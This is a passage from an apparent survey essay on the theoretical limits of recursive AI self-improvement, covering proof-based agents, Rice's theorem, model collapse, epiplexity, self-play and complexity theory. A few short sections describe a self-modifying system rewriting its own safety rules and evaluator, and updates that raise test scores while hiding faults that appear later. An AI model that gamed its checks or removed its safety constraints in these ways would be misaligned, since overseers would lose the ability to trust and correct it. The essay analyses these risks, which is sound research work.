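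The first theorem of Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. If how well it does depends only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result not very satisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance doesn't have to trust anyone. Their second theorem covers an agent that makes each decision as it comes, which can fall into traps. Suppose it gets $10 for pressing a green button twice and $5 for pressing a red one twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press. It may press red because it expects to press red the other time. The theorem has to assume that no such traps exist, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and they look for weaker assumptions.

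In both theorems, the agent has no reason to change because it already picks the best option by its own standards. The theorems help show how an agent's goals might stay the same over time, but they don't cover the case that matters for self-improvement, where an agent with limited time and ability wants to hand over to one that reasons better.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI took the probabilistic approach further in 2016 with logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market whose prices prevent any simple betting strategy from making unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner using this procedure gradually comes to trust its own later beliefs, and to expect its axioms to be consistent without having proved it. But there is no limit on how long this can take, and the procedure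 is much too slow to run on real problems. Because it is a theory of what to believe, it also leaves open when an agent should hand control to a successor.

The obstacle applies to an agent that requires proof, but it doesn't prevent an AI from training a better AI and measuring the result. The people who worked on it were mostly interested in safety. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that treats reliable reasoning about future versions as one part of ensuring that an intelligence explosion serves human interests.

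### Rice's theorem

An agent could look for a test that identifies the better of two programs instead of trying to prove things about its successor's reasoning. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a test that always works. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

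To see why, suppose a tester could determine whether any given program sorts lists correctly. For any program h, we could write a new program that runs h, throws away the result, and then sorts the list by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly only if h eventually stops. The tester could therefore be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The same argument works if "sorts lists correctly" is replaced with "performs at least this well".

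Rice's theorem rules out only a test that works for every program. It doesn't prevent a programmer from proving that a particular sorting program works, and it allows a test that sometimes returns "don't know". It also doesn't apply to what a program does within a fixed time on a fixed set of inputs, since anyone can check that by running the program. An AI choosing its successor can ignore the programs it can't assess. Schmidhuber similarly replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will encounter only a limited number of events.

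A more practical problem is that "better" may not have a clear meaning. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. There is no theorem for this, so the designer or the system has to decide what counts as an improvement.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) shows how to get proofs about particular changes. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change to a running system, along with a proof that the change meets some requirement. A small, trusted checker then accepts or rejects it. In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change its own rules for running them. One proposed change makes a number multiply the values after it when it appears in place of an operation, so (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4 and gives 24. The checker accepts this change because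 it comes with a proof that everything that worked before still works, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result, and the checker rejects it because no such proof exists.

The system can also change the checker's requirements, but only if another checker one level up approves. Each proof concerns one change and one definite property, so nobody has to prove that all future proofs will be reliable, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But the requirement in this example is only that existing behavior doesn't break, so the checker can't determine whether the new rule makes the interpreter better.

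### Testing instead of proof

Most people who build self-improving systems have given up on proof and rely on tests. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but evaluates changes to its own code by their scores on programming tasks.

Testing covers only the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case its axioms describe. If a program passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar cases. That would be good enough for many purposes, but small risks add up over a long chain of changes. If each of 100 successive changes has a 1% chance of doing harm that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such harm is 63%. Yampolskiy compares these errors to mutations, which can build up unnoticed over many generations until the system stops working or misjudges its own successors.

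Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a useless change will pass. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a system tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Running new tests on the winner reduces this problem but takes more compute. Tests also tend to measure how well a program performs now, so a change that raises the score could still make the next improvement harder to find. The proof in a Gödel machine has to cover all the later consequences of a rewrite, including its effect on later rewrites.

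A system that relies on tests can use improvements that nobody knows how to prove, including nearly everything that has made neural networks better. The tests don't have to be perfect. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) studies small neural networks, which reason without natural language, as they check their own solutions and try alternatives. It proves that this process improves results as long as the checking errors stay within certain bounds.

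Imperfect checking can help. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, checking would achieve nothing, and if it accepted wrong ones at a higher rate, checking would do harm. The checker has to do better than chance, but it doesn't have to understand how the model works.

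### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that lasting self-improvement requires much more self-knowledge than this. They conjecture that recursive self-improvement has a threshold, like von Neumann's threshold of complexity, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They call this ability introspection.

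One proposed design is a program that contains a full description of itself, simulates that description for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version, which then does the same. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows that such programs can exist. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly as its own transformed version does, so a program can work with its own source code without circularity. If the evaluator accepts only changes that come with the right kind of proof, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

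For a language model, the description would have to cover everything a later change might affect, including the weights, though it wouldn't have to be a copy of them. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models come close to this. A model's weights are far too large for it to read at one time, and its knowledge of its own behaviour is patchy. They cite one study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, and another, covering 21 models, that found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

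They prove their claim for an idealised program, under two assumptions. The program must be self-contained, meaning nobody gives it a copy of its own code. It must also compute its own changes, so random mutations don't count. If such a program can write anything into any part of its code, it must be able to reproduce all of that code. It cannot contain a literal copy of itself, so it must contain a more compact description and a way to expand it.

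The first assumption excludes the most realistic case, in which an AI agent in a laboratory can open the files that hold its weights and training code. Zhang and colleagues would say that such an agent depends on outside help, but whether the disk holding those files is outside the system depends on where one draws the boundary. If the system includes the model, the disk and the computers that run it, it already has a complete description of itself and the means to run it.

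A system can also improve without being able to change everything. An AI that could edit its training code but not its operating system could still train better successors. And a program can reproduce its own code without understanding what the code does, as bacteria do with their DNA. The proof therefore supports a need for access to one's own code, but the paper concludes that a system needs a "faithful functional self-model", one that predicts how it will behave and respond to changes. Evolution has produced improvements without such a model. Zhang and colleagues place random mutation below the threshold, where systems degenerate, although they also explain how copying with mutations allows von Neumann's machines to evolve.

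As evidence for the threshold, they point out that many existing loops stall. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse. Poor self-knowledge might explain this, but so might a checker that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the checker is the problem, a good set of tests would help more than introspection.

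The paper is more persuasive about safety. If a system can rewrite all of its own code, it can rewrite any safety rule in that code and the evaluator that enforces it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such rules should be kept where the system cannot change them, as Lenat had to do with part of Eurisko.

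## Can a system learn more than it was taught?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person without seeing a single human game. Its success seems to contradict the argument that a system cut off from the world can't improve itself. According to that argument, each round of self-improvement needs an idea that the previous round lacked, and such a system seems to have nowhere to get one. If a model learned everything it knows from human writing, it is hard to see how its output could contain anything more, and training a successor on that output looks like photocopying a photocopy. Two results from information theory seem to confirm this suspicion.

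### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose someone tosses a coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports the result to a computer. However long the computer analyses the report, it will never be right about the coin more than 90% of the time. To do better, it needs another witness or a look at the coin.

The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B on average. The witness's report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin, out of a possible 1. The data-processing inequality covers any chain M → X → Y in which M can influence Y only through X:

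I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

A model trained on a collection of text about the world cannot contain more information about the world than the text does. Training a second model on the first model's output can lose some of that information but never add to it.

Algorithmic information theory has a corresponding rule for individual objects. The complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The first million digits of π look random, but a short program prints them, so their complexity is low. For any computable procedure f,

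K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Processing x therefore adds, at most, roughly the length of the program that does the processing. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved a similar limit on how much information one object can carry about another, which holds even if the processing uses random numbers.

### Zenil's argument about language models

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) applies these results to a language model that trains on its own output. Standard training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data. A model already matches its own output, so training on an unlimited supply of it would change nothing. With a limited supply, the successor copies the chance features of the sample and tends to lose variety. The training doesn't favour better text over worse in either case. Zenil concludes that training on one's own output is not self-improvement,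 and that an intelligence explosion would also need a test of progress that the system cannot pass just by matching its own output.

He exempts any loop that has such a test, because it isn't closed in his sense. For example, a program might time its new code on a trusted benchmark, submit its proofs to a sound proof checker, measure the result of an experiment, or play a game with fixed rules. He also warns against assuming that an autonomous system will collapse, because it could work without people and still collect evidence from the world.

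In the first version of the paper, Zenil claimed to prove that collapse is inevitable once the share of outside data falls towards zero, and Chen and colleagues report that argument. In the revision, Zenil no longer treats this as a universal law, because the accumulated influence of outside data matters more than its share in the latest round.

Suppose that each model trains on a mixture of fresh data and its predecessor's output, with no sampling errors. If 10% of the data is fresh each round, 90% of the original model's error remains after one round and about 12% after 20. If the fresh share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error left after t rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(t + 1), which still goes to zero. But if the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

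Zenil also ran a small experiment in which learners had to identify a hidden program from part of its output. A learner that trained on its own guesses predicted the program's further output with 54% accuracy, little better than chance. A second learner, which could check randomly chosen guesses against the truth, reached 99%. A third, which chose which guesses to check, reached 100% and identified the program in fewer rounds. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so their consistency didn't show which of them had learned anything.

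The paper's full title says that superintelligence is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system builds explicit explanations it can run and test. The title claims more than the argument supports, because Zenil allows that an ordinary neural network might learn to do the same thing, and he does not derive a date for superintelligence. Developers already train models against proof checkers and software tests, so his result applies to a kind of loop that they have good reason to avoid.

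### Model collapse

Statisticians can show how a closed loop loses variety with nothing more than a bell curve. Suppose the heights of adults in a town follow a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, which makes the variance 100. A program learns this distribution as follows:

1. It measures n people and fits a normal distribution to them, using their mean height and their average squared distance from that mean. (This is the maximum-likelihood estimate.)
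2. It draws n imaginary people from the fitted distribution.
3. It discards the old sample, fits a new distribution to the imaginary people, and repeats.

The mean of a sample lies at the sample's own centre, so the people in it are slightly closer to that mean, on average, than to the true one. This makes the expected variance of the fit (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the distribution that the sample came from. With n = 100, each round loses only 1%, but the losses multiply:

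expected variance after t rounds = 100 × (1 − 1/n)^t

After 100 rounds, 0.99^100 or about 37% of the variance is left, so the standard deviation is about 6 cm and the program's imaginary town has hardly any very tall or very short people. The average height has also drifted, typically by about 8 cm, because each round inherits the errors of all the earlier ones.

A better formula for the variance doesn't solve the problem. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average over many runs at 100, but a few runs with large variances hold this average up. In a typical run, only about 36% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. (With the maximum-likelihood estimate, a typical run keeps about 13%.)

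Words disappear in a similar way. If one word in a thousand is "heron", a sample of a thousand words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that only copies the frequencies in that sample will never produce the word, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Zenil calculates that, for a finite vocabulary, expected diversity is also multiplied by 1 − 1/N each time N new samples replace the old ones.

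Researchers call this process model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The paper showed that when language models and simpler generative models train on their predecessors' output, they lose the rare parts of their data first. According to Zhang and colleagues, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reported that year that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data could cause collapse, after which adding more data would no longer help.

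Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it. In the height example, suppose the program keeps every sample and fits all of them each round. The expected loss of variance in round t is then 1/(nt²) instead of 1/n, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. With n = 100, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the true value, however many rounds follow, and the mean is typically off by no more than about 1.3 cm.

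More recent work, including Joshua Kazdan and colleagues' 2025 paper *Collapse or Thrive*, treats collapse as a possible outcome rather than an inevitable one. In Zenil's revision, the outcome depends on the size of each sample, how much old data the loop retains and how it updates the model. Careless training can cause model collapse. Engineers can prevent this decline by keeping the old data, but that alone doesn't produce self-improvement.

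### What AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network whose weights are random. The network suggests moves and estimates which side is winning. A search procedure uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

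In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use AlphaZero to show a problem with applying the classical theorems to learning. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm fit into a short program. By the inequality for K, the trained network therefore contains hardly any more information than that program, even though its weights take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and the value of each piece in different positions. The theorem is correct, because anyone with the short program can regenerate the weights. But this would take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and K does not count that time.

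The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, just as the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. Only someone with unlimited time to calculate would learn nothing from hearing the factors. In training, AlphaZero worked out some consequences of the rules of chess and stored them in a form that a computer can use within seconds, without adding any facts to the rules themselves.

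### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues make this precise by defining information relative to an observer with limited time. Consider all the programs P that can assign probabilities to possible data within a time limit T. For data X, choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures whatever still looks random.

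A string that repeats 01 has little entropy and little epiplexity. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks just like coin tosses to any observer without enough time to reverse the calculation. For that observer, a deterministic program has created new randomness but nothing to learn.

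Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15's results perfectly, so there was little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results were effectively noise to them. On rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving. The three rules are about equally short and took the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced data with high epiplexity.

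An observer with enough time could predict the final row of rule 54 by applying the rule 48 times. An observer with less time does better by learning which shapes move across the row and what happens when they collide, although these shapes appear nowhere in the rule. As the experimenters increased the compute, models that predicted the final row directly kept learning more structure. Past a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, probably because it had found the short, exact method of applying the rule step by step. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply.

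Predicting a text can require reasoning that writing it did not, which bears on the common belief that a model trained on human writing cannot exceed the people who wrote it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A novelist can choose the murderer first and invent clues to fit, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues also ran a small test of this idea. They used a program to generate sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to infer the missing probabilities from the sequence itself, even though the program contained no procedure for doing this.

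The order of the data also matters, which the classical theory does not allow for. The same researchers trained models on records of chess games in two formats. In one, the moves come before the final position, so the model can work out the position by simply tracking the moves. In the other, the position comes first, and the model has to infer the moves that led to it. The position-first format had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were equally good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

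Epiplexity is a new measure, and a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. It is appealing in practice because engineers can estimate it roughly from a training run. If a model's errors on the data keep falling for a long time, the data contain a lot to learn. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to choose and generate training data.

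Both classical theorems still hold, because they assume an observer with unlimited time. A closed system can learn the consequences of the information it already has, and there may be far more of these than anyone will ever work out, but it cannot learn facts that are independent of that information. For example, self-play cannot reveal the melting point of an untested alloy unless the system's knowledge of physics implies the answer and the system can carry out the calculation. Zenil takes nearly the same position, accepting that more computation can make more of the evidence usable while the total amount of information stays the same.

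### Checking and producing

AlphaZero can learn from its own games because the rules determine who won. In other fields, a system needs another way to check its answers, and this helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds on paper, but finding those factors from 8,051 takes much longer. Much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, though mathematicians have not proved that any such function exists.

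How much easier it is to check an answer than to propose one varies by task. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the difference as typically large in mathematics and minimal in correcting grammar. They suspect that it may be reversed in healthcare, with checking harder than proposing. Judging which research question is worth pursuing may be similar.

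When checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model can train on its own attempts that pass the check. STaR, a method from 2022, also gives the model the correct answers to problems it failed and asks it for reasoning that leads to them. ReST, from 2023, alternates between generating a large batch of answers and training on those that score well.

Suppose a model solves problems of some type on 10% of its attempts. In 16 attempts, it has an 81% chance of finding at least one correct solution. Training the model on the solutions that a checker marks as correct can raise its success rate on a single attempt far above 10%, even though the model wrote them all. The new information comes from the checker, which identifies the correct solutions. But if the model never solves a problem, it has no correct solutions to that problem to train on. According to Liu and colleagues, such methods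 stall once they have exhausted what the original model could produce.

A model can also check its own answers. Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) had models score their own output, filtered it by those scores and measured how much better the filtered answers were. They called the improvement the generation-verification gap, and found that one version of it grew steadily with the compute used to train the model. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024) described training on the filtered answers as "sharpening". It makes the model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly, but adds no information. If the model's ratings are sound, it can immediately give good answers that it would previously have found only after a long search. If it has a systematic misconception, sharpening will make it repeat the misconception more reliably.

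In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank checkers from formal proof systems, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and find that stronger checkers go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. In one study they cite, nine language models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology, but improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. They mostly moved the text towards the way the model would have written it anyway.

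### Systems that set their own problems

Even with a perfect way to check answers, a system needs problems to solve, and people can write only so many. In self-play for language models, a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. The same underlying model often plays both roles. Many of these systems reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time, because the solver learns nothing from tasks it always gets right or always gets wrong.

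Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, does this with short computer programs. The solver might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. R-Zero, also from 2025, has no such check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

The gains tend to come early. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. Its solvers peaked within about 50 training steps and improved only slightly in later rounds. Liu and colleagues list R-Zero and Dr. Zero among systems whose performance peaked early and then declined. In Absolute Zero, the proposer tended to generate trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged.

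*MM-Zero* (2026) is more encouraging. It applies the method, without outside data, to models that handle both images and text. One model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. Five rounds are too few to show whether this system would avoid the decline seen elsewhere.

To find out what goes wrong, Liu and colleagues set up self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task and estimated the epiplexity of the tasks the proposer generated. The epiplexity fluctuated wildly instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the tasks collapsed into a few repeated patterns.

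They argue that a better solver doesn't automatically produce a better proposer or checker. Once the solver outgrows its tasks, it learns little from them, while tasks that are far too hard look like noise. They recommend using the improved solver to update the other two roles, increasing the model's size or thinking time, and having the system look for outside material that suits its current level. These suggestions are sensible, but the experiments were small and diagnosed the failure without testing the whole remedy. By recommending outside material, they also concede part of Zenil's point.

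### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, offers a useful way to sort these cases. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines an agent inside a sealed system and an observer outside who judges its performance but cannot influence it. The agent can learn only from some substitute for the observer's judgment that the designers built into the system. He argues that it can master any desired capability under three conditions:

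- **Feedback:** The substitute must be informative enough to learn from, and must continue to agree with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** The agent's experience must remain broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Capacity:** The agent must have enough memory and compute.

Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because even a perfect judge cannot reward a move that the agent never tries. Feedback is the harder condition to meet in ordinary language. Predicting the next word keeps a model close to human text but gives it no guidance beyond that text. Human raters know what they want, but consulting them means the system is no longer closed. A second model trained to imitate the raters keeps the system closed, but the agent may find answers that this model scores highly and people would not.

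Mathematics avoids most of this difficulty. Schaul describes an imaginary system that contains an agent, a proof checker, a collection of conjectures and a store of smaller results. The checker only has to verify proofs, not find them. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a conjecture, and the observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Schaul wrote. By proving easier statements and reusing the results, the agent could gradually prove harder ones, eventually including the hypothesis.

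For the rest of language, Schaul proposes that agents play many narrow games, such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A critic would then only have to decide which games are worth playing, which should be easier than judging every sentence. Eventually, the agent would invent its own games, but Schaul admits that nobody knows whether a measure such as its rate of learning would be enough to keep it improving in the intended direction.

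Applied to the cases above, the conditions give the following picture.

| Loop | Feedback | Coverage | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting heights to imaginary people | None | Shrinks every round | Sufficient | Collapse |
| AlphaZero | Exact, from the rules | Self-play keeps producing new positions | Very large compute | Play beyond human level |
| Training on checked solutions | Reliable in mathematics and code | Only problems the model sometimes solves | Usually fixed | Gains, then a stall |
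| Revising one's own translations | The model's own taste | Narrows towards the model's habits | Probably sufficient | More fluent, not consistently more faithful |
| Absolute Zero | Exact, from running the code | Drifts towards trivial tasks | Fixed | Early gains, then instability |
| R-Zero | Majority vote of the solver's answers | Depends on the proposer | Fixed | Early peak, then decline |

Absolute Zero is the most instructive row because it had problems even though its checker is as exact as AlphaZero's. When AlphaZero plays chess against itself, its opponent improves as it does, so the difficulty rises automatically, whereas Absolute Zero has to find the right difficulty for the programming tasks it proposes.

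The conditions explain failures better than they predict them. "Broad enough" and "sufficient" have no agreed measure, so after a loop stalls, people can always say that one of them must have been missing. Epiplexity might eventually measure coverage, but Liu and colleagues caution that it is not yet widely validated.

"Any desired capability" is also too strong. Schaul asks readers to imagine what knowledge a circle of philosophers might have produced if they had talked undisturbed for thousands of years. They could have developed a great deal of mathematics, but they could not have counted Jupiter's moons without a telescope, because nothing they knew at the start implied the number. An AI that built a telescope or ran its own experiments would escape this limit, even without human help, but it would need materials and energy and would have to wait for the results.

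## Where do mathematics and physics set a ceiling?

Materials and energy are finite, so no machine can improve itself forever. But this limit doesn't show that self-improvement would end after a few steps, or that it can't start.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, and Yampolskiy gives the game as an example of a problem on which no further improvement is possible. But this ceiling didn't prevent programs from overtaking the best human players in the 1990s. A critic who cites a ceiling as a barrier to superhuman AI therefore has to show that it lies close to human ability.

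### What no program can compute

Some precise questions have no program that always answers them correctly. Turing's example, on which Rice's theorem depends, is whether a given program will eventually stop. His result has a short proof:

1. Suppose that a program H could take any program and correctly predict whether it stops.
2. Write a program D that gives its own code to H and then does the opposite. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever. If H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops.
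3. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to an evaluator that decides whether to accept an update. It constructs an update that works out what the evaluator will decide about it, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Any evaluator must therefore accept a bad update or reject a good one. Letting the evaluator make random choices doesn't solve the problem, because no evaluator can have at least a two-thirds chance of being right about every possible update. The problem also remains if the evaluator only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, since the list can contain an update of the same kind.

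This is a limit on certainty. As with Rice's theorem, an evaluator can get round it by rejecting any update it can't verify, or by judging each update only on what it does in a fixed time. But Moser and colleagues show that over many rounds of fixed-time tests, each update can raise the test score while lowering the true one. For example, if the tests last an hour, each update might make the system slightly faster in that hour but add a fault that takes a week to appear.

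In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite a broader result, a proof by Chien-Ping Lu that a system stays in the same class of computable functions however often it revises itself. Rewriting is itself a computation, so if a program rewrites itself a thousand times, one ordinary program could simulate the whole history and then run the final version. The final version can therefore compute only what an ordinary program can, and it will never solve Turing's problem unless something outside the system supplies the answers.

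Chen and colleagues take this to mean that internal revision can't produce the "qualitative capability jump" that people often expect from recursive self-improvement. That is true only of jumps between classes, which are defined without regard to time or memory. A program that answers in a second belongs to the same class as one that takes a trillion years, and a computer from the 1950s could run any current AI system if it had unlimited memory and time. Everything from a pocket calculator's successors to a superintelligence may belong to one class, and nobody has shown that people are outside it. The revised version of the paper, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), explicitly denies that the result limits practical improvement or its speed.

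Lu's revision focuses more on how a learner can know when it no longer needs its teacher. Suppose a hidden rule picks some of the last three binary digits of a number, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the chosen digits are 1s. A learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and is told no, yes and yes. Two rules fit these answers, one using the last two digits and the other using only the third from the end, but they give different answers for 1. If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, it could have worked out the answer for every number.

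Here the learner can tell which questions are sufficient because it knows what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no program can determine this for every possible family of rules from their code alone. In practice a learner may not need to. In one of Lu's experiments, 99% of the questions came from a narrow set. Learners that waited for the rare remaining questions so they could be certain became independent in only 5% of trials. Learners that aimed for an error rate below 2% did so in 91% of trials, and their average error was about 0.3%.

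Yampolskiy reports another apparently severe limit, Matt Mahoney's proof that the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. Anyone who has the first version can regenerate the millionth by running the process and stopping at the right point, which requires only the number 1,000,000, or 20 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge. But, as with AlphaZero, this measure of complexity doesn't include the time needed to regenerate the later version.

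### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all learning and search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose each day is either sunny or rainy, and a forecaster sees ten days and predicts the eleventh. There are 2,048 possible sequences of eleven days. Each ten-day record can be followed by either sun or rain, so any forecasting rule is correct for exactly 1,024 of the sequences. Across all of them, a forecaster who expects patterns to continue does no better than one who expects them to break.

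Chollet used this result in his 2017 essay to argue that general intelligence does not exist. He thought that intelligence is always specialised for some kind of problem, and that human intelligence is specialised for the problem of being human. If so, an AI has no general intelligence to increase. Yampolskiy adds that searching through all possible designs for a mind would be hopeless for the same reason, since the searcher would have no way to know where to look.

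Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds that are almost all disorderly, while ours is very orderly. Counting possible files shows how rare order is. Fewer than one in a million files of a given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits without losing information, because there are too few shorter files to represent them all. Yet ordinary compression software shortens a long English text by more than half. The theorem's average gives such texts almost no weight. If real-world problems followed that average, people would be no better at solving them than chimpanzees.

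This is a good reply to the strong form of Chollet's argument. A weaker form still holds, because the theorem proves that no set of assumptions suits every possible world. But a learner's assumptions only have to suit this world, and some apply very widely. AlphaZero, for example, used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The theorem doesn't imply that evolution gave people the best possible assumptions, so it doesn't set a ceiling near the human level.

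### Hard problems and better algorithms

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can at least check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

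3-SAT is the standard example of a hard problem in NP. It has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2^n possible choices. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

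Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP differ, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and that better solutions will then come from more hardware and not from more intelligence. For recursive self-improvement, the argument would run as follows:

1. Designing a better AI involves solving problems at least as hard as 3-SAT. (True of some formal versions.)
2. No algorithm solves every case of these problems in polynomial time. (Widely believed.)
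3. A more intelligent designer therefore can't solve them much better than a less intelligent one. (Contested.)

The third step doesn't follow. 3-SAT is a counterexample, since researchers kept finding faster algorithms for it that were still exponential. In August 2026 the online problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* listed a record of about 1.307^n steps. With 100 variables, better ideas alone had cut the number of steps from about 10^30, for trying every choice, to roughly 420 billion.

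The second step concerns the worst cases, which may be rare in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three nodes is as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case. Engineers can now train networks with billions of weights because their data are not the worst case and they don't need the best possible weights. Finding the shortest tour of a set of points is also a classic hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points in a problem from chip making.

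If P equaled NP and the resulting algorithm were fast enough to use, self-improvement might become much easier. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls an old joke that whoever proved the two equal would win all seven million-dollar Millennium prizes, because the algorithm could find proofs for the other six problems. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, without such an algorithm. Fortnow writes that he is running out of practical problems, other than breaking codes, that would still need P to equal NP. If he is right, the difference between P and NP can't be much of an obstacle to self-improving machines.

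### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many claims that certain algorithms are impossible rest on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some number c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The record of 1.307^n equals 2^(0.386n), so the hypothesis allows better algorithms to lower the 0.386, but not to bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

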